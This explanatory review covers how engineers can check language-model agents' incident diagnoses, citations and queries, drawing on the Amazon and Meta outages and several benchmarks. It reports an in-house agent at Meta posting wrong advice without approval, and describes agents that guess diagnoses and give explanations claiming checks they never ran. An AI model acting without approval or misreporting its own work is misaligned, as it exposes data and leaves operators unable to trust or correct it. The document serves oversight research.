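# Explanation and Transparency for Operators Who Must Verify a Language Model's Recommendations

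## What an engineer must decide before acting on a model's advice

Engineers who run cloud services, networks and industrial systems increasingly take advice from large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a prompt. A *recommendation* may be a diagnosis of a fault, a proposed fix, or both. The *operator* is the engineer who runs the live system and decides whether to act on the recommendation. Operators can rarely inspect how a model reached its advice, so they have to judge it by what the tool shows them, such as the data it read, the documents it cites or its own account of its reasoning. Researchers who study explanation and transparency try to establish what such material proves and when it misleads.

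The use of AI agents has spread faster than the means of checking their answers. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Sixty-two percent said they often use AI agents to find the cause of a failure, and over half said they could not measure whether the agents' answers were correct. Splunk, which ran the survey, sells monitoring software and so has a commercial interest in the second figure.

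### Two incidents in March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon reviewed a series of outages on its retail website. It said publicly that in one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But it called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. It also denied that AI-written code contributed to any of the outages, that its cloud business AWS was involved, and that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

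Press reports dispute some of this. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times account that an internal document for the review listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, until someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review an engineer's work before any code change. This seems to conflict with the company's denial, but they could both be true if the new rule applies to every engineer and not only to those who use AI. The same report says Amazon's AI assistant Q helped trigger a disruption on March 2 that led to about 120,000 lost orders. This may be the wiki incident, since Amazon admits to only one that involved AI tools, but neither account makes the connection.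 The larger outage of March 5, with 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that went into production without the formal documentation and approval process.

The other incident happened at Meta. The Information, which first reported it from internal communications and an incident report, describes a software engineer who used an in-house AI tool to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The tool posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and this gave unauthorised staff access to sensitive company and user data. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It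 said that nobody mishandled user data and, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, that it had no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

Accounts of the incident differ on how much the tool was to blame. The Information attributes the exposure to an agent "taking action without approval". Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent only answered a question, that a footer marked the answer as a bot's, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton did not specify the checks. Knowing from the footer that the advice came from a bot does not help a reader decide whether it is correct.

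The public record does not show what either engineer saw on screen, including whether Amazon's tool displayed the wiki page and the date of its last edit, or whether Meta's cited a source or attached a confidence label. Nobody outside the two companies can therefore tell whether better disclosure would have prevented either incident. The incidents do show that a human decision between the model and the live system is not enough to stop bad advice. Both are cases of *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, whether or not the person was careless. Experiments on what makes overreliance more or less common have given mixed results.

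### How an agent produces a recommendation

Much of this work is *root cause analysis*, which means finding the fault that caused an incident rather than its symptoms. It relies on *telemetry*, which consists of the logs, metrics, traces and events that a running system records about itself. An *agent* is a language model that calls tools, such as database queries, in a loop and reads the results before it answers.

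An example from *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) illustrates this sequence. The researchers built a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, by planting known faults in working data systems and asking agents to find them. In the example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million. No test fails and no error message appears. The fault is three steps upstream, in a table of exchange rates whose dates have slipped, so that it supplies the previous day's rates. A payments table uses those rates to convert foreign payments into dollars, a revenue table draws on the payments table, and the dashboard reads the revenue table.

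An investigation starts from a symptom, which monitoring software usually reports. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule for metrics, which raises an alert when a value is more than three standard deviations from its mean. This rule can miss a real fault. The dashboard's error is about 2.4 percent of expected revenue, so no alert fires if the standard deviation of daily revenue is above roughly 0.8 percent. There are also too many log messages to fit in a model's prompt, so the paper keeps only the first instance of each high-volume message, but a filter like this can remove a line the engineer needs.

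**Retrieval of documents.** Software then searches wikis, past incident reports and runbooks (step-by-step guides for handling incidents) for passages that resemble the alert, and adds them to the prompt. A passage may be out of date, as happened at Amazon. It may also concern a different system, or its author may have been mistaken. For the revenue case, Kwok and colleagues planted an issue-tracker entry that wrongly gives the dashboard's own query as the cause.

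**Queries to telemetry.** In the most common design, the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Riddell and colleagues describe this as a loop of thought, action and observation. In a variant, the model first draws up a plan, then revises it as results arrive. Other agents write their own analysis code. *EviRCA* (2026) describes an agent in which a planner repeatedly instructs an executor to write and run Python over raw telemetry, and criticises this approach as costly and unstable. In its alternative, fixed code handles detection and extraction, and the model does only the final reasoning. An agent can query the wrong table or the wrong hour. It can also misread a correct result, such as by mistaking a running total for a current level, or treat the output of an imagined tool call as fact. More data does not always help. The older open-weight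 models that Riddell and colleagues tested often did better without traces, the records of calls between services, because the many trace alerts drew attention away from rarer and more useful signals.

**Synthesis.** The model now turns what it has gathered into a diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure in agents' records, and many of them belong to this step:

- citing an alert or log entry that does not exist
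- blaming the component that reported a symptom in place of the one that caused it
- placing a cause after its effect
- settling on one hypothesis too early
- keeping a claim after a later result has contradicted it

Some failures are harder to spot because the diagnosis is half right. In one example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test built on cloud incident reports, a model correctly named file upload as the affected component but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a configuration change in a global load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The answer still scored well on automatic measures of word overlap because most of its wording matched the true report. Stronger models still have this difficulty. According to the summary in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* of a talk by Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026), AI is superhuman at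 observing logs and traces but still weak at telling causation from correlation.

Last, the model turns the diagnosis into a proposed action, such as restarting a service, reversing a change, or editing a setting. A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a good fix. An operator who reran the revenue calculation without first correcting the exchange rates would get the same $124 million. An action can also fix the original problem but cause damage elsewhere, so the operator has to consider how much harm a mistake could do as well as how likely it is. According to Help Net Security, bad code in production is a bigger problem than a bad alert threshold, which takes a minute to undo.

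An error at any of these points carries through to the final recommendation. That recommendation reads just as fluently whether the agent traced the fault through three tables or started from an outdated ticket.

### Is the diagnosis right, and why did the model give it?

An operator can ask two questions about a recommendation, and each calls for different material. The first is whether the diagnosis is right, which is a question about the live system. In the revenue case, the operator can answer it by checking the dates in the exchange-rate table, and the model's internals have no bearing on the answer. *Supporting evidence* is data or documents that help the operator judge whether the recommendation is correct, however the model reached it.

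The exchange-rate table cannot show why the model gave this diagnosis, because that is a question about the model. The usual answer is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of why a model gave an output, which the model itself or a separate method produces afterward. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what influenced the output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, because models can write fluent reasons as well as fluent diagnoses.

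Kwok and colleagues show that an agent can give a correct answer without investigating properly. In their worked case, two agents both named the exchange-rate table. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced the path down to the dashboard. The other read only the dashboard figure and a build log, then guessed. Across the benchmark, seven proprietary models found the right cause 48 percent of the time on average. For the average model, 18 percent of those correct answers were unsupported, meaning the agent had inspected less than half of the accepted chain of evidence. This figure may slightly overstate the guessing, because the scoring recognises only one chain and an agent could have found another valid route. A more important limitation here is that the score records what an agent opened, and an agent can open a table without the contents influencing its answer.

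Suppose the guessing agent says it compared the dates in the exchange-rate table and found them a day behind. An operator who checks the table will confirm the diagnosis, but the explanation is false because the agent never opened the table. Now suppose another agent accepts the planted ticket, recommends rewriting the dashboard query, and reports that it relied on the ticket. Its explanation is faithful, but its diagnosis is wrong. In Amazon's incident, the tool would likewise have given a faithful explanation for wrong advice if it had told the engineer that the advice came from the wiki.

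The first question matters more for the decision at hand. An operator who has confirmed the slipped dates can repair them without knowing anything about the model. But operators under pressure cannot check everything, and a faithful explanation helps them decide where to look first. If it shows that the agent relied on one old ticket, they can start by checking that ticket. An unfaithful explanation does harm even when the diagnosis is correct, because it leads the operator to believe that the tool investigated when it only guessed, and to trust it too much next time. Reading an explanation does not reveal whether it is faithful, so researchers have to test for this, typically by changing something in the input and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change to match.

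### Why the operator cannot simply look inside

A large language model is a *black box* to its operator, who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot inspect or interpret its internal computation. One reason is that many providers sell access only to the model's output and keep its weights on their own servers. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model's behaviour depends on them.

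Having a model's weights would not help an engineer much. Riddell and colleagues chose models, partly for privacy, that a company could run on its own machines, and the largest had 104 billion parameters. An operator can copy every parameter of such a model and record every intermediate value as it runs, but hardly any of those values on its own corresponds to something an engineer would recognise, such as an exchange rate or a failed disk. Specialists can find meaningful patterns among the values, but their methods recover only part of the computation, and no on-call engineer could apply them during an outage.

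The same question can also get different answers, because a model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software usually draws one at random. With an agent, the differences compound, since a different first query returns different data, which leads to a different second query. An explanation of one run may therefore not hold for the next. Operators can sometimes reduce the randomness, but small numerical variations in the hardware may still change the output.

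An operator may also be able to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many models write before the final answer. However, providers may withhold this text or show only a summary. Even the complete text is the model's own account of its reasoning, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

An operator, then, can see only material around the computation. The tool can display the queries it ran and the data they returned, and it can cite the documents it used; both are supporting evidence if they bear on the claim. It can also score each part of the input by its influence on the output. Methods that do this are called *feature attribution*, or *context attribution* when they score the documents and data in a language model's prompt. These scores address why the model answered as it did, as does the model's own explanation, which is the easiest material to produce.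 A confidence label, perhaps with a list of rival diagnoses, is useful to the extent that it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80 percent of the claims labelled 80 percent turn out to be true. The operator can also look at the result of testing the proposed action on a copy of the system or a small part of it. This result bears directly on whether the fix works but reveals almost nothing about why the model suggested it.

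## Showing the queries and the data behind a recommendation

An agent investigates a fault by running queries, and the software around it can save each query with its result. Ordinary code writes this record, so the record does not depend on the model's account of what it did. Vendors of monitoring tools already advertise this feature. Grafana Labs, for example, promises in *Grafana Assistant* (2026) that every response from its assistant includes the query it ran and the source of the data. This is a marketing claim, and the company reports no test of whether the feature helps engineers catch more mistakes.

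### What a useful record contains

*Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) reviews research on agents in operations and proposes minimum contents for such a record. The record should include the definition of each query with its time, scope and filters, and each tool call with its parameters, permissions, outcome and output. It should also link every claim in the recommendation to its evidence. The paper draws this list from the literature and does not test it on operators. The table shows what an operator can do with the main items.

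| Item in the record | What an operator can check with it |
|---|---|
| Query text | Whether the query matches the question |
| Data source | Whether the agent read live data, or an old copy or outdated page like the wiki in Amazon's incident |
| Time window | Whether the data covers the start of the fault, in the right time zone |
| Filters | Whether a condition removed the failing cases |
| Rows returned | Whether the agent had anything to reason from, and whether a size limit cut the result short |
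| Failed or refused calls | What the agent tried to see and could not |
| Sources never consulted | Which other causes the agent did nothing to rule out |

Filters would matter in the revenue case described earlier, where the dates in an exchange-rate table were off by a day. An agent that looked only at payments made in dollars would find every one correct and might conclude that the payments table had no errors. An operator can spot this mistake by reading the filter, but not from a summary that says "payments checked, no errors".

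Row counts help operators catch a different mistake. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026), a study of database queries written by language models, describes a common class of errors in which the query runs normally but returns only zeros, blanks or no rows. If a query searches for a status that the table spells differently, for example, it can return no rows, and the model can easily report this as "no failed payments in this period". An operator who sees a row count of zero beside that claim has reason to check it.

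The record should keep the query and not only a summary of the result. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou point out that a reviewer who has only the summary depends on how the agent summarised. An operator who has the query can run it again. This works best if the system also keeps a snapshot of the data, because someone may have repaired the exchange rates since the recommendation, and the same query would then show nothing wrong. Snapshots take up storage and may contain sensitive information, so companies have to decide how much to keep and who may read it.

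A log of the agent's calls omits sources it never consulted, so someone has to compare the log with a list of what the investigation needed to find them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes such lists for 754 faults in two test applications. In one fault, a currency service receives no traffic because the routing rule selects only copies labelled "production", and the running copies lack that label. Confirming the fault takes three facts: the rule matches no copies, the rule requires the label, and the copies do not have it. An agent can still name the right fault without checking the copies' labels.

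GPT-5, now an old model, gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1 percent of cases on one application and 29.4 percent on the other. The researchers also read 100 such investigations by three models to check that their lists were not too strict. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without checking the configuration behind it, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other five, it had reached the cause by a valid route that the lists left out. An operator who sees that the agent never read the labels can read them before changing the routing rule.

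### Log-Insight: reducing the record to a few figures

A full record of an investigation may be too long to read during an outage. Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Insight*, describe a system at Huawei that gives engineers a handful of statistics to check. A 30-minute incident there can produce over two million log lines, about 26,000 times as much text as the company's language model accepts in one request. Ordinary code therefore does most of the analysis, and the model mainly writes the report at the end. The system works in six stages:

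1. **Sampling.** It draws 10,000 log lines at random. It then takes extra error lines, spread across differently structured messages so that common messages do not crowd out rare ones.
2. **Interpreting the columns.** Engineers have written rules for what counts as a failure, such as that return code 990000 means a database timeout. A model works out which column holds the error code or severity, and the system stores the answer for next time.
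3. **Grouping messages.** A program called Drain3 groups messages that differ only in details such as a number or an address.
4. **Compression.** The system keeps a column's values if there are at most 50 different ones, or if the number of different values is under 5 percent of the number of rows. For other columns it keeps one sample and a measure of how varied the values are. Return codes survive this step and request IDs do not.
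5. **Comparing errors with successes.** It looks for values that are much more common in error logs than in success logs.
6. **Writing the report.** The model receives the engineers' rules, the flagged values with their percentages, up to 30 message groups and a timeline of errors. It returns a ranked list of possible causes.

Compression may lose a real cause. Suppose a sample of 1,000 lines comes from 60 hosts. That is more than 50 values and more than 5 percent of the rows, so the published rule would reduce the host column to a single sample, and the comparison would probably leave out a faulty host.

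The fifth stage flags a value *v* if it meets both of these conditions:

P(*v* | error) > 0.01

P(*v* | error) / (P(*v* | success) + ε) > 3

The value must appear in more than 1 percent of error logs and be more than three times as frequent there as in success logs. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

In the paper's example, host 10.140.111.13 appears in 15.3 percent of error logs and in no success logs. It easily meets the first condition. The paper does not give the value of ε, but if it were 0.001, the ratio would be 0.153 / 0.001 = 153, and the host would pass for any ε below 0.051. The system flags the host, and the report shows the ratio as infinite.

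A hypothetical host that appears in 12 percent of error logs and 5 percent of success logs meets the first condition, but the ratio is about 2.4, so the system does not flag it. A host that fails on only some of its requests could produce figures like these, so an unflagged host may still be faulty. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues chose the thresholds to suit their own systems and have not studied how much the results depend on them.

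A flagged value may not be the cause, either. In the same incident, the system also flagged a client version, 12.11.30.303, which appears in 26.5 percent of error logs and no success logs. If customers with that version mostly connect to that host, a client bug could make a healthy host look faulty, or a broken host could make a sound client version look faulty. An operator can tell which is at fault by counting the version's errors on other hosts and the host's errors with other versions.

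The host and the version together cover at most 41.8 percent of the errors, and less if any log line contains both values, so most of the errors remain unexplained. The model's summary attributes the errors to a range of eight hosts, but the published example gives figures for only one of them. The percentages count log lines, not failures, so a component that writes ten lines per failure counts ten times as much as one that writes a single line.

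The Forensic Evidence section of each report reproduces these figures exactly as the fifth stage computed them. Engineers can check them against the log database in under 30 seconds, according to Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues. The figures may not match the database exactly, because the first stage deliberately oversamples rare error messages.

The researchers tested the system on 11 past incidents, running it ten times on each. A run scored 1 if the true cause came first in the list, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and 0 if it was missing. The average score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.790 over the 110 runs. The true cause was among the top three in over 90 percent of runs and missing from four runs. Another language model did the scoring, and a human expert who scored a fifth of the sample agreed with it over 90 percent of the time.

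The researchers also tried simpler methods on three of the incidents. Log-Insight scored 0.84 on average, against 0.56 when the model received grouped messages without the statistics and 0.45 when it received random log lines. The advantage was largest on the biggest set of logs (3.5 million rows) and small on a set of 1,325 rows. So the statistics seem to help the model find the cause in large volumes of data, but this comparison does not test whether they help an engineer judge the answer.

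The evidence on engineers is qualitative. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues report that the operations team consistently named the ability to check the figures as the main reason for adopting the tool. Engineers used the evidence section to plan their next steps even when they already trusted the conclusion. The paper does not state how many engineers commented or how the researchers collected the comments, and the study had no comparison group working without the evidence section. No one measured how often a check led an engineer to reject a wrong diagnosis.

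### ARGUS: recording failed calls as well

Log-Insight reads only logs, whereas ARGUS, a research system, uses several kinds of data about applications that run on Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of machines. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) developed ARGUS with an industrial partner that chose to remain anonymous.

When an alert appears in the company's Slack channel, ARGUS first looks up matching runbooks, similar past incidents and background notes on the affected part of the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, then queries the cluster's state, metrics, logs and messaging system through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The connections are read-only, so the agent cannot change the cluster regardless of what the model writes.

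The prompt instructs the model to cite a numbered piece of evidence for each factual claim, list any signals it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" where evidence is missing. Code also enforces a minimum set of evidence that the agent must read. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, the code rejects any report from an agent that has not read both the program's state and its logs, and sends the agent back to read them.

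ARGUS posts its report as a reply to the alert. The report gives the cause, a list of evidence with the origin of each item, recommended fixes, and a confidence label that code computes from the record of calls. The report ends with a block called Evidence Coverage, which lists the runbooks, past incidents and notes that the system used and counts the successful, failed and skipped calls for each connection. Slack collapses this block by default, so an engineer in a hurry may never open it.

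**Tests with injected faults.** The researchers caused ten faults in a test cluster and ran ARGUS once on each. Before the runs, they wrote down which kinds of data an experienced engineer would consult. ARGUS gathered all the expected kinds in eight of the ten cases, and 75 of its 82 tool calls succeeded.

Four of the seven failures were requests for machine information that the agent had no permission to read. Two involved message streams for which it had no credentials, and one was a refused request for a storage setting it no longer needed. None came from a badly written query. In the two cases with missing data, the agent found the cause another way, and the coverage block reported the failures.

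Senja and colleagues state that ARGUS named the correct root cause in all ten cases, including three that began with the same alert but had different causes. A stricter rating produced slightly lower marks. Two raters scored each report on three criteria, and a working on-call engineer settled their disagreements.

| Criterion | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report names the specific fault | 8 | 2 | 0 |
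| Evidence supports every claim about the cause | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The fixes are concrete enough to carry out | 7 | 1 | 2 |

In one of the two failures on fixes, the advice was too vague to act on. Despite the instruction to cite evidence, ARGUS also told the engineer to inspect the connection to a password store, although nothing in the evidence concerned that store. In the other, ARGUS correctly found that an image (the packaged copy of a program that Kubernetes downloads and runs) did not exist under the given name, but it suggested a command that searched Amazon's image store for an image that came from Docker Hub. The on-call engineer also lowered four scores on which both raters had agreed, which suggests that some of these flaws are hard to see without experience of running such systems.

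In interviews, the researchers showed reports to six on-call engineers at the partner company. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". None wanted the agent to act fully autonomously, and several described extending its powers gradually, starting with a short list of approved commands.

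Senja and colleagues conclude that the system is reliable at diagnosing what went wrong but less reliable at recommending fixes. The ratings support this only weakly, since eight reports earned full marks for the diagnosis and seven for the fixes. The interviews and the kind of mistakes in the fixes are stronger evidence. The engineers all worked for the company that had helped develop the tool, so they may have judged the diagnoses more leniently.

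They valued ARGUS most on unfamiliar problems. They estimated that it saved 20 to 30 minutes on incidents in the messaging system and two to five minutes on routine ones. Four of the six found the reports too dense to read under pressure, which is a problem for any proposal to add more of the record.

One engineer described a real incident, separate from the ten tests, in which a scheduled job failed. ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes could not download the job's image. A clean-up policy in Amazon's image store had deleted the image, but ARGUS was not connected to Amazon's cloud and so had no access to the policy. An engineer who acted on the report alone might upload the image again, only for the policy to delete it later.

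A record of every query would not have revealed this gap. When the agent requests data and is refused, the record shows a failed call. Here the agent had no tool for requesting the data, so every call in the record could have succeeded. Four of the six engineers raised limits of this kind. Senja and colleagues propose that the agent should flag what it could not observe. One way might be to print a list of the systems the application depends on and mark those the agent cannot reach, but someone would have to keep that list up to date.

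### Queries that run but answer a different question

The queries discussed so far have been sound. A database rejects a query with a grammatical mistake, but it runs a query with the wrong meaning and returns a result that may look ordinary. *TAHOE* (2026), which covers generating queries in the database language SQL, calls this a semantic error and gives the example of a query that keeps only the first row of a ranking when the user wanted ties included.

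The same mistake could easily happen in operations. Suppose an operator asks which hosts have the most errors, and the agent writes:

```sql
SELECT host, COUNT(*) AS errors
FROM logs
WHERE level = 'ERROR'
GROUP BY host
ORDER BY errors DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

If two hosts have 412 errors each, the query returns one of them. The operator restarts that host and leaves the other running. The source, time window and error count are all correct, and only the last line of the query reveals the problem.

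A list of sources is no substitute for the query text, because a query can be wrong even when the sources are right. *PromCopilot* (2025) tested a tool that writes queries for Prometheus, a common system for storing metrics. In 45 of its failed cases (59 percent), the tool had retrieved all the information it needed about the system and its metrics but still wrote the wrong query.

Software can catch some of these errors. *SQLens* (2025) combines warnings from the database, such as a filter that matches nothing, with a language model's check of the query against the question. The database warnings are dependable and take little computation, but they would not help with the two tied hosts, where every part of the query matches real data. To find that kind of error, a person or another model has to compare the query with what the operator wanted to know.

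### How well people catch these errors

Studies of people making this comparison have mostly involved analysts and students, not engineers during an outage. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote their own queries, and half used a commercial tool, built on the older model GPT-4o, that wrote the query and displayed it for them to check and edit.

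The people with the AI tool were 31 percent faster per question but got 46 percent right, against 64 percent for those who wrote their own queries. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be chance, and part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out. The kind of error is more informative, because 34 of the 65 wrong answers with the tool came from queries that ran cleanly and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors have the name Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that returned 39 instead of 21 because it also matched the surname Adams, which they could have seen from the query on their screen.

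Silent errors are not unique to AI, since they also accounted for 26 of the 43 wrong answers from hand-written queries. Participants' positive remarks while they worked did not reliably predict a correct answer, so an operator's feeling that a query looks right is probably weak evidence that it is.

The order in which people check the assistant's procedure and the data may contribute. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) observed 22 analysts checking an AI assistant's analyses. The analysts could read the assistant's explanation and code and open the data tables at every step. In 41 of 52 checks, they began by looking at what the assistant had done, and they often turned to the data only after something looked wrong.

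This order can mislead. In one task the assistant had to count the different products that customers bought in November and later returned, but it counted every returned unit, including repeats of the same product. One analyst used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then approved the result because it matched. Analysts who caught errors often found them in the tables. One noticed that the data included a brand called "Nivea Men", which the assistant had left out of a ranking of Nivea products. For an operator, this suggests writing down what the query should return before reading the agent's explanation, and looking at a few rows as well as the total.

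The difficulty remains with newer models. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, asked 16 people to repair complex faulty queries, mostly using ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The participants completed 37 of 59 attempts, and 24 of the 37 repairs were correct. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the query and 1.3 minutes verifying the repair. Most traced the query clause by clause or ran it to see whether the output looked right, and only three compared individual rows with the requirements.

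Participants in this study knew that each query was wrong, and Gu and colleagues warned their participants that the assistant might make mistakes. An operator gets no warning about a particular query and may well catch fewer errors.

A second model might do better than a hurried reader. On the same repair tasks, GPT-5.4 alone reached 90 to 100 percent accuracy. People with ChatGPT did worse, perhaps partly because they gave it too little information. Over half of their prompts about a query left out both the task requirements and the layout of the database. Some people did this on purpose because they wanted a hint, not a solution. An operator has no reason to withhold this information and can give a second model the original question, the query and the table layout, and ask whether the query matches the question. Sullivan and colleagues did not test this use, and a second model may misread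 an ambiguous question in the same way as the first.

### What the agent read and how it used it

Even if the operator checks the queries and finds nothing missing, the model may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from good data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-14B collected all the required evidence and then gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.7 percent of cases on one application. For GPT-5 the figure was 3.9 percent, so stronger models seem to make this mistake less often.

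Log-Insight had the same problem. In two of the four runs that missed the true cause, the statistics had correctly identified the relevant signal and the prompt contained it, but the model favoured another explanation. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues think this happens when an unfamiliar error code competes with a causal explanation the model learned in training. The record cannot confirm this guess about the model's internal workings, but an engineer who reads the evidence section can still notice the neglected signal and follow it up.

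To make such cases rarer, the developers are testing a version in which the model must first link each claim to a piece of evidence. An operator could then see at once when a claim has no evidence or when the evidence does not support it. But the model would write the links itself, so it could attach a suitable statistic to a conclusion it had reached in some other way.

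## Citing documents, and checking that they support the claim

Queries show what a system is doing, but seldom what an engineer should do about it. That advice usually comes from documents such as runbooks, wikis, manuals and incident reports. A tool can cite a document for each claim so that the operator can read the passage. The citation can still mislead if the document doesn't support the claim or no longer describes the system.

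### How software attaches a citation

Many tools retrieve documents before the model writes anything. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) describes an assistant at Purdue University that answers questions from researchers who use the university's computing clusters. Software splits 849 pages of documentation into passages of up to 900 characters. For each question, one search looks for passages with a similar meaning and another looks for passages with the same words, because a search by meaning can miss exact terms such as command names. Each search returns up to 40 passages. A small model ranks the passages, and the best six go into the prompt of a larger model, Llama 3.1, which is instructed to answer only from them and to cite the pages it used.

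Other tools match documents to claims after the model has written its answer. *CiteFix* (2025) describes a version in which a second language model takes each factual point and returns the number of the most relevant reference. The operator can then check the point against that reference, but the reference cannot show where the answer came from, because the software chose it afterward.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, using four datasets. It reports a consistent trade-off between citing more claims and citing them correctly. Retrieval affected quality most in both approaches, so a team whose tool cites badly should probably check its retrieval first.

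### Four checks on one runbook

Suppose a database fault makes orders pile up in a queue, waiting for a program called a consumer to process them. A tool recommends stopping the consumer on Friday evening and restarting it on Monday, when the database team will have finished its repair. It says no orders will be lost because the queue keeps messages for seven days, and cites the queue's runbook. The runbook does give seven days, but the team upgraded the queue in the spring, and the new version deletes messages after 24 hours. An operator who follows the advice will lose most of the weekend's orders.

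| Check | Result for this citation | How the operator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | Pass | Open the link |
| It supports the claim | Pass: it gives seven days | Read the passage |
| It is current and authoritative for this system | Fail: it describes the old version | Look up the setting in the live queue |
| The model drew on it | Unknown | Neither the runbook nor the answer reveals this |

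The last result is unknown because seven days is a common setting for queues. The model may have learned the figure in training and cited the runbook only because it contained the same number.

An up-to-date document, such as a runbook for the payments queue, can also lack authority for the system in question. A report on last year's outage is good evidence of what happened then, but weaker evidence of how the system works now. Barezi and colleagues met this problem when they trained a model on past support tickets. Some replies described a temporary state, such as a cluster being down for maintenance, and a model that learned from them might report an outage that had ended long ago. The researchers wrote rules to remove such replies.

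Software can check that a document exists without using a language model. The check is necessary because models sometimes invent references. *GhostCite* (2026) extracted 331,809 academic references from models' answers and found 50.3 percent of them invalid. The researchers inspected 400 of the invalid ones by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

A tool that can cite only what it has retrieved avoids most of this problem. Barezi and colleagues remove any link that did not come from one of the assistant's two tools, and conclude that the assistant retrieved every page it cites. But only one tool searches documents. The other is the model trained on tickets, which answers from what it learned in training, so the filter as described could let through a link that this model made up.

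### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim. A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if no single citation fully supports the claim but its citations together do.

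Suppose the tool's full answer about the queue makes four claims and gives five citations.

| Claim | Documents cited | Do they fully support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue keeps messages for seven days | Queue runbook | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Stopping the consumer halts billing and email receipts | Billing manual, receipts wiki page | Yes: each covers one half | 2 of 2 |
| Restart the consumer with the "drain" option | Queue runbook, past incident report | No: the runbook describes a restart without that option, and the report concerns another service | 0 of 2 |
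| The backlog will clear in ten minutes | None | No | None to count |

Citation recall = 2 / 4 = 50 percent

Citation precision = (1 + 2) / 5 = 60 percent

Judging a tool requires both recall and precision. A tool that cited every document it had for every claim could score well on recall, but its precision would be poor. If it cited documents only for its safest claims, it could score well on precision, but its recall would be poor.

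Both measures count the seven-day claim as a success, although it is no longer true. They also give every claim equal weight, while an operator has much more to lose from a mistake about deleted orders than from one about how long the backlog takes to clear.

### What audits have found

Liu and colleagues applied these measures in early 2023 to four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human judges assessed answers to 1,450 varied queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentence. Answers that the judges found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

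More recent models usually link to a real page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the specific claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote research reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were relevant. The pages supported the specific facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model.

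When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance hardly changed. A long incident investigation also involves many tool calls, so its citations may deserve more suspicion than those in a quick answer. However, the experiment covered only web research and only two models, both since superseded.

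The scoring may make the citations look worse than they are. If a citation ended a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. The software also scored each source separately, so the billing manual and the receipts page in the example above would each have failed. A language model did the scoring, after the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments.

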